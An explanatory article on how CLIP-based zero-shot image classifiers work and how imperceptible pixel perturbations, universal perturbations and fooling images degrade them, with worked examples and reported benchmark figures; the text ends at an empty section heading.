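# Adversarial robustness of zero-shot image classifiers built from contrastive image-text embeddings

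## How image-text models classify images and how they are attacked

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "dog" or "truck". For most of the 2010s, researchers built one by training a neural network on pictures that people had labelled with those classes, so a new set of classes required new labels and new training. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, removed this requirement. It has one network for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. A user can then define a classifier by writing down the names of the classes. Such a classifier is called zero-shot because it needs no labelled training images for the task. However, changes to the pixels that no viewer would notice can reduce its accuracy from above 70% to zero.

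### Learning from pairs of images and texts

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images collected from the web with their accompanying text. The image encoder, either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, turns each picture into a vector, and the text encoder, a transformer, does the same for each sentence. A linear map gives both outputs the same number of dimensions (512 or 768 in the vision-transformer versions). CLIP then normalises each vector by dividing it by its length, so that only its direction matters. The dot product of two normalised vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

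Training proceeds in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768. Write uᵢ for the normalised vector of image i, vⱼ for that of text j, and sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ)/T, where the temperature T is a learned number that ends up at about 0.01. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks out the right text for image i among all N texts in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks out the right image for text i. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of ln 32,768, about 10.4, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0. Lowering L pulls the N matching pairs together and pushes the N² − N mismatched pairs apart, which is why the method is called "contrastive". Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but dropped this approach because the model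 learned too slowly.

The loss contains no term that measures how much uᵢ changes when the pixels of image i change slightly. Radford and colleagues augmented the training images only with a random square crop. An encoder can therefore achieve a very low loss and still give two nearly identical images quite different embeddings.

### From class names to a label

Building a classifier starts with a list of class names. A bare name makes a poor text, partly because web captions are mostly sentences and partly because single words are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes. Radford and colleagues therefore put each name into a prompt template, and found that "A photo of a {label}." alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

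The averaging happens among the vectors. If tⱼ(k) is template j filled with the name of class k, g is the text encoder with its output normalised, and M is the number of templates, then the class embedding wₖ is

wₖ = mₖ / ‖mₖ‖, where mₖ = (1/M) Σⱼ g(tⱼ(k))

and for an image x with image encoder f the predicted class is

ŷ = argmaxₖ cos(f(x), wₖ)

The classifier compares the image's vector with every class embedding and chooses the class with the highest cosine similarity. Dividing each cosine by T and applying a softmax turns the cosines into probabilities without changing which class ranks first. Work on defences still uses this rule. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) states it with a single template, while other groups average over a fixed set of templates, so accuracies from different papers may be based on slightly different class embeddings.

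An invented example in three dimensions shows the steps. Suppose two templates give the class "dog" the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), which has length 0.906, so the class embedding is (0.883, 0.331, 0.331). Let the embedding of "cat" be (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) and that of "truck" (0, 0.6, −0.8). A photograph of a dog arrives, and the image encoder maps it to (0.8, 0.48, 0.36). The three cosine similarities are:

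- dog: 0.883 × 0.8 + 0.331 × 0.48 + 0.331 × 0.36 = 0.985
- cat: 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.902
- truck: 0 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0

The classifier labels the photograph "dog" with a margin of 0.083, where the margin is the similarity to the true class minus the similarity to the closest wrong class. Suppose someone alters the photograph so that its vector rotates by about 16 degrees to (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The similarity to "dog" falls to 0.901 and the similarity to "cat" rises to 0.979, so the classifier now labels the photograph "cat".

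The class embeddings stayed the same in that example, as they always do once the user has fixed the names and templates. Radford and colleagues describe the result as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. An attacker who can change only the picture can therefore affect the classification only by changing f(x). On unmodified pictures, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

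These encoders are also used for tasks other than classification. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two openly available models that answer questions about pictures, pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a large language model. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models*, a 2025 survey, found that CLIP-type encoders are the most common choice in such systems. Many newer systems use SigLIP, a variant whose loss treats each image-text pair separately. The encoder is often kept frozen while the rest of the system is trained. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 210 models by pairing each of 70 varied vision encoders with each of three language models, and updated only the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder.

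A model that uses a frozen image encoder inherits the encoder's weaknesses. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) used invisible pixel changes to try to make LLaVA output six sentences of their choosing, each on 25 pictures. They succeeded in all 150 attempts. A zero-shot classifier has the same weakness in a simpler form, since it chooses a label only by comparing the cosines between the image's vector and the labels' text vectors.

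### Adversarial images and how to find them

Adversarial attacks on image classifiers are older than CLIP. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with an imperceptible, deliberately chosen perturbation that changes a network's prediction. The same images often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable, so network depth alone cannot be the cause.

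For a zero-shot classifier the definition has three parts. Given an image x with true class y, an image z is adversarial if

argmaxₖ cos(f(z), wₖ) ≠ y, ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and z is a valid image.

Here ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each pixel's three colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software divides them by 255 before use, which is why budgets are written as fractions such as 4/255.

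| Budget ε | Largest change per value | Share of the full range | Where a value of 120 can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 level | 0.4% | 119 to 121 |
| 2/255 | 2 levels | 0.8% | 118 to 122 |
| 4/255 | 4 levels | 1.6% | 116 to 124 |

Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and think an attentive user could notice changes of 4/255. The budget limits how much each value may change, but not how many values may change. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 values, and the attacker may change them all, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

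Finding those directions is easiest for a white-box attacker, who has the encoder's weights, the class names and the templates, and can compute gradients through the whole system. This level of access is realistic for CLIP because OpenAI published its weights. Weaker attackers can only send images to the classifier and see its answers, or prepare images on another network in the hope that they also fool this one. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attacked a CLIP ViT-B/16 (a mid-sized vision transformer) on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 42.8% under one attack that only queried the model, and 0% under iterative white-box attacks.

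The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, starting from the original or from a random point within the budget. L is the classification loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class y, so a high loss means a wrong or uncertain answer. The gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest point inside it.

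For example, suppose a pixel value starts at 120, with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255. If the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises to 121, 122, 123 and 124. A fifth step would raise it to 125, but the projection returns it to 124. The other 150,527 values change at the same time, and the attack recomputes the gradient at each step because the best direction for one value depends on the current values of the others. "PGD-10" means ten such steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

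PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. Evaluations have since become stricter, and many use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks.

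### Training against the attack, and keeping score

The same paper gave adversarial training, the most widely used defence, its usual form:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that most increases the loss for each training image x. The outer minimisation is ordinary training of the network's weights θ on those attacked images, and E is the average over the training data. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and training alternates between the two steps.

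This takes a lot of compute because ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations per image. Repeating CLIP's whole training this way would take about eleven times the original compute. Fine-tuning the finished encoder takes far less. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images with ten PGD steps per image, which required about 28 million gradient computations. The original training made 32 passes over 400 million pairs, which required 12.8 billion, so the fine-tuning added roughly 0.2%.

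In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) were the first to pose the problem of adapting CLIP to resist attacks on tasks it was not trained for. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes min-max training as a defence that is still widely adopted, and the fine-tuning methods it reviews differ mostly in the loss they use.

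Researchers judge a defence by three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Images that it mislabels before the attack count as failures, so if a classifier gets 700 of 1,000 images right and an attack flips 420 of those, clean accuracy is 70% and robust accuracy is 28%. The 28% is an upper bound, because a better attack might flip more images. Zero-shot robustness is robust accuracy on datasets and classes that were not used to train the defence.

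A model fine-tuned for robustness on one dataset can have much lower robust accuracy on others. When Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet at 4/255 using the method of Mao and colleagues, its robust accuracy at that budget was 44.3% on ImageNet but averaged only 31.9% on 13 other datasets. It was 2.1% on one of these, where the task is to identify the model of an aircraft.

Without any defence, CLIP has next to nothing to lose. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, give figures for the small ViT-B/32 version under PGD-10 at the smallest usual budget, 1/255:

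| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (general objects) | 85.7 | 14.7 |
| OxfordPet (cat and dog breeds) | 87.4 | 1.0 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 83.9 | 0.7 |
| Flower102 (flowers) | 65.5 | 1.1 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.5 | 1.1 |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6 | 0.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 40.6 | 3.0 |
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft models) | 20.1 | 0.0 |

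Average accuracy falls from 59.6% to 2.4% under attack. The accuracy that remains on Caltech101 is probably due more to the mild attack than to the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 100-step attacks at 2/255 against the larger ViT-L/14, and its accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 83.3% to 0.0%. Its average accuracy across their 13 zero-shot datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0%.

### Robustness to a change of image source

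These numbers may surprise readers who know CLIP as a robust model. That reputation comes from tests on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, without any search for pixel changes that would fool the model. Radford and colleagues used seven datasets drawn from sources other than ImageNet's, including sketches, video frames and artistic renderings of objects. Networks trained on ImageNet are much less accurate on such pictures than on ImageNet itself, and zero-shot CLIP shrank this gap by up to 75%. In a typical case reported by Wang and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ImageNet and 35.1% on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions such as paintings and sketches, while a CLIP model with a similar image encoder scores 59.9% and 60.5%.

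Much of CLIP's tolerance of renditions seems to come from having seen similar pictures in training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined LAION-200M, a public collection of web images that can stand in for CLIP's private data. At least 7.9% of it consisted of renditions, against 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. When they trained CLIP on 57 million images, all natural photographs, it did noticeably worse on renditions. If the tolerance does depend on having seen similar pictures, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to attacks, because the web does not contain perturbations computed against one particular encoder.

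CLIP appears, if anything, less robust to attack than ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that changed a model's prediction. With an iterative attack closely related to PGD, the median was 0.004 (about one level out of 255) for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and 0.001 (about a quarter of a level) for the CLIP version. Some of that difference may reflect CLIP's lower clean accuracy on ImageNet (66.9% against 84.2%), since an image the model already misclassifies needs no perturbation. An ordinary image file cannot store a quarter of a level, so a perturbation that small works only if the attacker can feed numbers directly into the network.

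Making a model more robust to attacks can also make it less robust to difficult unmodified images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models, as a group, were less accurate than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify. Schlarmann and colleagues made a more direct comparison, testing the same ViT-L/14 before and after fine-tuning by the method of Mao and colleagues with a perturbation budget of 4/255. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy under attack at that budget rose from 0.0% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on the unmodified images fell from 87.9% to 74.3%.

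## From a small change in the image to a wrong label

Once a user has fixed the class names and templates, zero-shot CLIP is an ordinary image classifier. Let W be the matrix whose K rows are the class embeddings, and let u be the image's normalised vector. The scores that enter the softmax are

s = W u / T

A ResNet classifier trained on labelled images also ends by multiplying a feature vector by a matrix, but it learns that matrix during training. For CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, the text encoder produces all of W, which has 1,000 rows of 768 numbers.

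Attacks written for ordinary classifiers therefore work on CLIP unchanged. They need W, which anyone can compute from the published text encoder and the class names. An attacker who does not know the names can often guess them, because they name what the pictures show and a near-synonym usually has a similar vector.

The wording of the prompts seems to have little effect on how fragile the classifier is. When Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-written prompts of a ViT-B/16 with automatically learned ones, the median size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it rose from 0.0009 to 0.0010 of the pixel range. This suggests that the image encoder is the main source of the weakness.

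### How far the image vector has to move

Suppose the classifier correctly ranks class y above class j. The lead of y over j is

m = u · w_y − u · w_j = u · (w_y − w_j) > 0

and if j is the closest wrong class, m is the margin. An attack replaces u with u + d. Class j can overtake y only if the lead falls to zero or below:

(u + d) · (w_y − w_j) ≤ 0, that is, −d · (w_y − w_j) ≥ m

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side of the second expression is at most ‖d‖ ‖w_y − w_j‖. It follows that

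‖d‖ ≥ m / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The two classes tie along a flat boundary through the origin, and the right-hand side is the distance from u to that boundary. Because class embeddings have length 1, ‖w_y − w_j‖ = √(2 − 2 w_y · w_j), so the distance depends only on the margin and on how similar the two embeddings are.

For example, an image might have a similarity of 0.28 to the right class and 0.25 to the closest wrong one, and the two class texts might have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. Then m = 0.03 and ‖w_y − w_j‖ = √0.4 = 0.632, so the boundary is 0.03/0.632 = 0.047 away. Since the image vector keeps length 1, it has to rotate by about 2.7 degrees to reach the boundary. The old and new vectors would still have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

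The class with the second-highest similarity does not always have the nearest boundary, because the distance to a boundary depends on the spacing of the class embeddings as well as the margin. Consider a third class with a similarity of 0.24 to the image and 0.5 to the text of the true class. The true class has a larger margin over this class, at 0.04, but ‖w_y − w_j‖ is 1, so the boundary would be only 0.040 away.

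Measured similarities are about the size assumed here. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used a ViT-L/14 to compare ten famous paintings with ten captions, each giving one painting's title and artist. The cosines between the paintings and their own captions ranged from 0.27 to 0.33. The lead over the best wrong caption ranged from 0.07 for Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* to 0.17 for *Las Meninas*. If the captions had a similarity of 0.8 to each other, these leads would put the boundary 0.11 to 0.27 away, or 6 to 16 degrees.

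These are easy cases, since Freiberger and colleagues picked paintings that the model was unlikely to confuse. Margins between two breeds of dog are probably much smaller. *MF-CLIP* (2023) describes CLIP's margins as compressed within specific domains.

An attack can move the vector much further than any of these distances. In one case, Freiberger and colleagues changed a natural image by up to 15 levels per pixel value and measured a cosine of 0.29 between the vectors before and after. This corresponds to a rotation of 73 degrees and a distance of 1.19, about 25 times the 0.047 in the worked example. Their 15-level limit was large by the standards of the field, so the result illustrates how far the vector can move rather than the effect of a typical attack.

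### Why tiny pixel changes are enough

The distance to the boundary is a fact about vectors, but the attacker controls pixels. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) links the two with a first-order expansion of the encoder:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J δ

Here δ is the pixel change and J, the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each coordinate of the embedding changes with each pixel value. If J refers to the normalised embedding, the lead of y over j changes by approximately g · δ, where g = Jᵀ(w_y − w_j) has one entry per pixel value. The most damaging δ within a budget ε moves every value by the full ε against the sign of its entry in g. It lowers the lead by

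ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|), with N = 150,528 for a 224-by-224 image

A margin of 0.03 disappears if each of the 150,528 pixel values reduces it by about 0.0000002 on average. Changing all the values together can therefore change the label even when changing any one of them barely affects the encoder's output. The approximation holds only for small changes.

Random noise of the same size shifts the lead much less because its effects mostly cancel. If all entries of g had equal size, changes with random signs would typically shift the lead √150,528 ≈ 388 times less than the worst-case changes. Consistent with this, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that Gaussian noise at 4/255 barely moved CLIP's embeddings of 1,000 ImageNet images.

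Nie and colleagues also found greater sensitivity to changes in high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, than in low ones, which carry broad shapes. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that high-frequency attacks did at 2/255, and the low-frequency attacks left visible wavy patterns.

An undefended classifier loses nearly all its accuracy under attack. As noted earlier, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the ViT-L/14's average accuracy from 73.1% to 0.0% at 2/255, and it was not robust on any dataset. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.0% on STL-10, a set of ten easy object classes, and from 52.0% to 0.0% on PCAM, where the task is to say whether a tissue image contains a tumour. Guessing between PCAM's two classes would score about 50%, so a score of zero means that the attacker chose the answer every time.

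### The gap between image and text vectors

A cosine of 0.3, which is an angle of 73 degrees, is low for a correct pair, because training was supposed to bring matching pairs together. It is low because CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the sphere, a separation called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022), which first described it, reports a distance of 0.82 between the centre of the image vectors and the centre of the text vectors.

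The contrastive loss can be close to zero despite the gap because it depends on differences between similarities. Suppose every matching pair in a batch of 32,768 has a similarity of 0.30 and every mismatched pair has 0.10. With T = 0.01, the difference of 0.20 becomes 20 in the exponent, and the loss is ln(1 + 32,767 × e⁻²⁰), or about 0.00007. The loss is so small that further training would change little, even though no image is close to its text.

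Researchers still disagree about why the gap appears. Before training, the two encoders place their outputs in two tight, separate clusters. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them and then aligns the image-text pairs only in the remaining directions, so the original separation survives. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) also found that the gap remains after long training.

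Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, think the loss creates the gap. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. There was no text and no initial separation, yet at T = 0.01 the two encoders' outputs moved apart almost immediately. Their explanation is that the loss penalises similarity between an image and the wrong texts, and moving all images away from all texts is an easy way to reduce that similarity. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the combination of this loss and a high-dimensional space, and proposes the name "contrastive gap".

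None of this directly affects the margin. Suppose someone adds the same vector c to every class embedding, moving the texts as a group towards the images. Every similarity u · w_k changes by the same amount, u · c, and the difference w_y − w_j does not change. Similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 might become 0.78 and 0.75, but the margin is still 0.03 and the boundary is still 0.047 away.

Chowers and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers that choose the nearest text by distance. Such a classifier assigns the same labels if the shift is at right angles to the directions in which the texts differ. The theorem holds for any image vector, including those of attacked images, so closing the gap in this way cannot change robust accuracy.

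The same paper nonetheless concludes that the gap harms robustness, because it uses "robustness" in a different sense. Chowers and colleagues add noise to the text vectors, which tilts the boundaries between classes. A given tilt moves a boundary more at a greater distance from the texts, so images across a wide gap change labels more often. Closing the gap helped in their experiments with random noise, coarse rounding of the embeddings and rephrased answers. The result does not carry over to pixel attacks, which move the image vector and leave the boundaries fixed.

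### Attacks that need no class names

The attacks so far aim at a class boundary. A label-free attack ignores the classes and moves the image's vector as far as possible from where it was:

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The search has to start from a randomly perturbed image because the cosine is at its maximum of 1 when δ = 0, so the gradient there is zero. Recent evaluations of defences include this attack alongside others that, unlike it, use class names. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), for example, runs it for 50 steps at 4/255, along with targeted attacks, which try to force one chosen wrong label.

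Attacks that don't use the class names are almost as effective as those that do. Nie and colleagues attacked a ViT-B/16 at 4/255 on ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 63.9%. Label-free PGD reduced this to 0.1% and label-free AutoAttack to 0.0%. The versions that used the class names also reduced it to 0.0%.

One such image can be misclassified under many different lists of classes. A photograph of a beagle might go to a classifier for dog breeds, another for animals and a third for indoor and outdoor scenes. Each has its own boundaries, but all of them use the same vector u, and the attack could push u across any boundary that is closer than the length of its displacement. An error is not guaranteed, since the vector could move parallel to a boundary without crossing it. With 1,000 classes, however, there are 999 boundaries around the true class, and in the ImageNet test the vector crossed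 one nearly every time.

Errors can also spread between systems that share an encoder even when the attacker targets one system's output. Schlarmann and colleagues used perturbations of 4/255 to make images that ruined OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the same images to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5. Images made to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

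### One perturbation for many images and many encoders

An attacker can go further and look for a single δ that works on every image. Such a universal perturbation takes time to compute once, and afterwards an attack consists of one addition. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, built one from the label-free objective, averaged over ImageNet images and over a collection of CLIP-type encoders:

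minimise the average over x and i of cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 12/255

Computing gradients through 64 encoders at every step would take a lot of computation, so the method uses only a few at a time. It favours encoders that the current perturbation fools least and those the method has rarely used. On a collection of 16 encoders, using one per step took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8 GPU-days and gave a comparable result.

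Huang and colleagues tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the collection, across eight classification datasets. They report the share of clean accuracy that the perturbation destroys, so a fall from 60% to 15% counts as 75%. The share averaged 75.6%, ranging from 57.1% on STL-10 to 97.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The best earlier universal perturbation reached 51.6%. The share rose with the size of the collection, from 48.4% with one encoder to 69.2% with 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. The same perturbation reduced caption scores by 29.6% for LLaVA and 64.1% for BLIP2, another model that describes pictures.

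These numbers come from attacks with a budget of 12/255, three times the 4/255 that an attentive user could notice. Attacks with small budgets and a single source encoder transfer poorly. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, made image-specific attacks at 1/255 on one CLIP architecture and tested them on others. On several datasets, these images lowered the ViT-B/32's accuracy by no more than 20%, though they would have reduced the source encoder's accuracy to almost zero.

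How well a perturbation transfers also depends on the architecture of the encoder it was made on. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made on vision transformers worked on convolutional encoders, but those made on convolutional encoders did badly against vision transformers. An attacker without the target's weights can therefore succeed, but needs a larger budget or a varied set of public encoders, many of which are available for download.

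### Images that match every caption

CLIPMasterPrints, the images that Freiberger and colleagues introduced, exploit the shared space in a different way. Each is a single image with a high similarity to many unrelated texts at once. The search maximises the lowest of the similarities, so that no caption is left behind:

maximise over x: min over k of cos( f(x), w_k )

For the ten paintings, an image that started as random pixels scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every caption, while the real paintings never scored above 0.33. For 25 ImageNet classes, one such image outscored 99.92% of the real validation images of those classes. A version that started from a natural photograph outscored 99.76%, but this took changes of up to 15/255, and limits of 10/255 or less gave poor results. A search that used only the model's scores, without its weights, produced an image that outscored 97.92%. For the other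 975 ImageNet classes, which played no part in the search, the images outscored between 74% and 89% of real images.

An image with a similarity of 0.54 to every text mainly affects image search. A search engine ranks images by their similarity to the query, so one such image in a database could come first for hundreds of queries. It gives no class much of an advantage in a classifier, which ranks the class texts by their similarity to a single image.

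This difference also explains why the modality gap matters here when it does not matter for the margin. Split each text vector into a part c common to all texts and a part v_k of its own. When a fooling image u′ competes with a real image u for text k, its lead is

(u′ − u) · (c + v_k) = (u′ − u) · c + (u′ − u) · v_k

The term with c no longer cancels. Real images lie across the gap from the texts, so an image that crosses part of it gains similarity to every text. Freiberger and colleagues partly closed the gap by shifting the image and text vectors towards each other, which made the attack harder but didn't stop it. The share of real images that the best fooling image outscored fell from 99.92% to 3.2%, then rose to 63.2% when they made new fooling images against the shifted model.

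### Is the contrastive objective to blame?

Supervised classifiers are also vulnerable to small pixel changes, so the weakness is not specific to models trained with a contrastive loss. Neither that loss nor the usual supervised loss has a term for stability under such changes. In tests by Wang and colleagues at 8/255, an iterative attack left four supervised ImageNet networks with between 0.0% and 2.1% accuracy.

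Smaller changes do suffice for CLIP, and this holds beyond the ViT-B/16. Wang and colleagues compared four pairs of encoders using DeepFool, a method that repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated boundary, and NES, which estimates gradients from the model's answers alone. The table gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation in levels out of 255:

| Image encoder | Clean accuracy, supervised / CLIP (%) | DeepFool, supervised / CLIP | NES, supervised / CLIP |
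|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 / 59.9 | 0.5 / 0.05 | 6.9 / 0.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2 / 62.3 | 0.6 / 0.08 | 7.4 / 1.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 / 63.4 | 1.2 / 0.2 | 22.7 / 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 / 66.9 | 1.0 / 0.2 | 24.2 / 2.8 |

The supervised networks withstand changes roughly four to eleven times as large. CLIP's lower clean accuracy probably explains only part of this difference. If images that a model mislabels before any attack count as needing no perturbation, the median image for CLIP's ResNet-50 is more fragile than about five-sixths of the images it labels correctly, compared with about two-thirds for the supervised ResNet-50.

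The ranking can also reverse when perturbations are computed on a different model. Wang and colleagues computed them on a separate ResNet-152 and transferred them to a supervised ResNet-101 and its CLIP version. With a single-step attack, the median perturbation that fooled the supervised network was 0.035 of the pixel range, against 0.079 for the CLIP version. The supervised network probably has more in common with the ResNet-152 than CLIP does, so this result is better evidence of similarity between networks than of robustness.

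Using larger encoders has not solved the problem. Nie and colleagues found that average accuracy on general object datasets under PGD at 1/255 was 4.0% for both ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-L/14, although clean accuracy rose from 76.7% with the smaller model to 83.7% with the larger one. Larger encoders do seem harder to fool with a universal perturbation, since Huang and colleagues' selection rule, which favours encoders that resist such perturbations, often picked large transformers trained on large datasets.

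Models trained with newer recipes also have this weakness. The nine unseen encoders in the X-Transfer tests included a SigLIP model and others from the EVA, CLIPA and MetaCLIP families, which changed the training procedure or the data. Freiberger and colleagues also made images that fooled SigLIP. SigLIP scores each image-text pair separately, so the weakness does not require softmax competition among all texts in a batch.

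Fine-tuning results are the strongest evidence that the shared embedding space is not itself the cause of the fragility. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained only the image encoder on attacked images and left the text encoder unchanged, average accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 0.0% to between 42% and 46%, depending on the method. A classifier whose last layer is defined by text can therefore be considerably robust if its image encoder is stable. It is harder to say whether contrastive training makes an encoder more fragile than supervised training would, because CLIP and the supervised networks also differ in their training images and in whether they were trained on ImageNet's labels. Answering this would require comparing two encoders with the same architecture and training images, one trained with captions and the other with class labels.

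## What the softmax temperature changes and what it does not

The contrastive loss leaves one number behind in the finished classifier: the temperature T, which divides every cosine similarity before the softmax. For an image with normalised vector u and class embeddings w₁ to w_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(u · w_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(u · w_j / T)

The softmax temperature T does not change which class scores highest, so changing it after training cannot make a classifier more robust. It does change the confidence of each prediction and the gradient that an attack follows, so a badly scaled softmax can make a fragile classifier score well in a robustness test.

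### How CLIP learns its temperature

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so at T = 1 the probabilities would be nearly uniform no matter how good the encoders were. In the earlier example, where matching pairs had a similarity of 0.30 and mismatched pairs 0.10, the loss was 0.00007 at T = 0.01. It would be 7.5 at T = 0.07 and about 10.2 at T = 1, which is barely better than the 10.4 from random guessing.

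CLIP learns the logarithm of the logit scale 1/T, which keeps T positive. Radford and colleagues started T at 0.07, a logit scale of about 14, and capped the scale at 100 because training was otherwise unstable.

The loss itself pushes the scale upwards. Write β = 1/T, and let vⱼ be the text vectors in the batch, with vᵢ the right one for the image. The derivative of the image's loss with respect to β is

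∂L/∂β = Σⱼ pⱼ (u · vⱼ) − u · vᵢ

The derivative of the loss with respect to β is the average similarity over all texts, weighted by their probabilities, minus the similarity to the right text. It is negative whenever the right text ranks first, so gradient descent raises β and lowers T. Only badly ranked pairs have the opposite effect. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, a 2024 study of how to keep training CLIP models, reports that T was exactly 0.01 in all the ones it covers. This is the lowest value that the cap on β allows, so T would probably have fallen further without the cap.

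The temperature T used in training also affects the encoders. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) proves that, if some encoders can separate right from wrong texts well, a trained model will usually rank the right text first with a margin of at least T. It also constructs a case in which the margin is at most about T, and reports that margins on real data shrink as T falls. At T = 0.01, a wrong text whose similarity is 0.10 lower than the right text's contributes only 0.000045 times as much to the softmax sum, so widening the gap further barely reduces the training loss.

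This may help explain why CLIP's margins are so small. A higher training temperature would not necessarily make CLIP robust, because robustness also depends on how far a pixel change moves the image vector, and the 2023 analysis included no attacks. Raising T can also make further training less effective. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, CLIP models that continued training from starting temperatures between 0.1 and 1 learned less from the new data and lost more of their zero-shot accuracy than those that started at 0.01.

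### Why the predicted class stays the same

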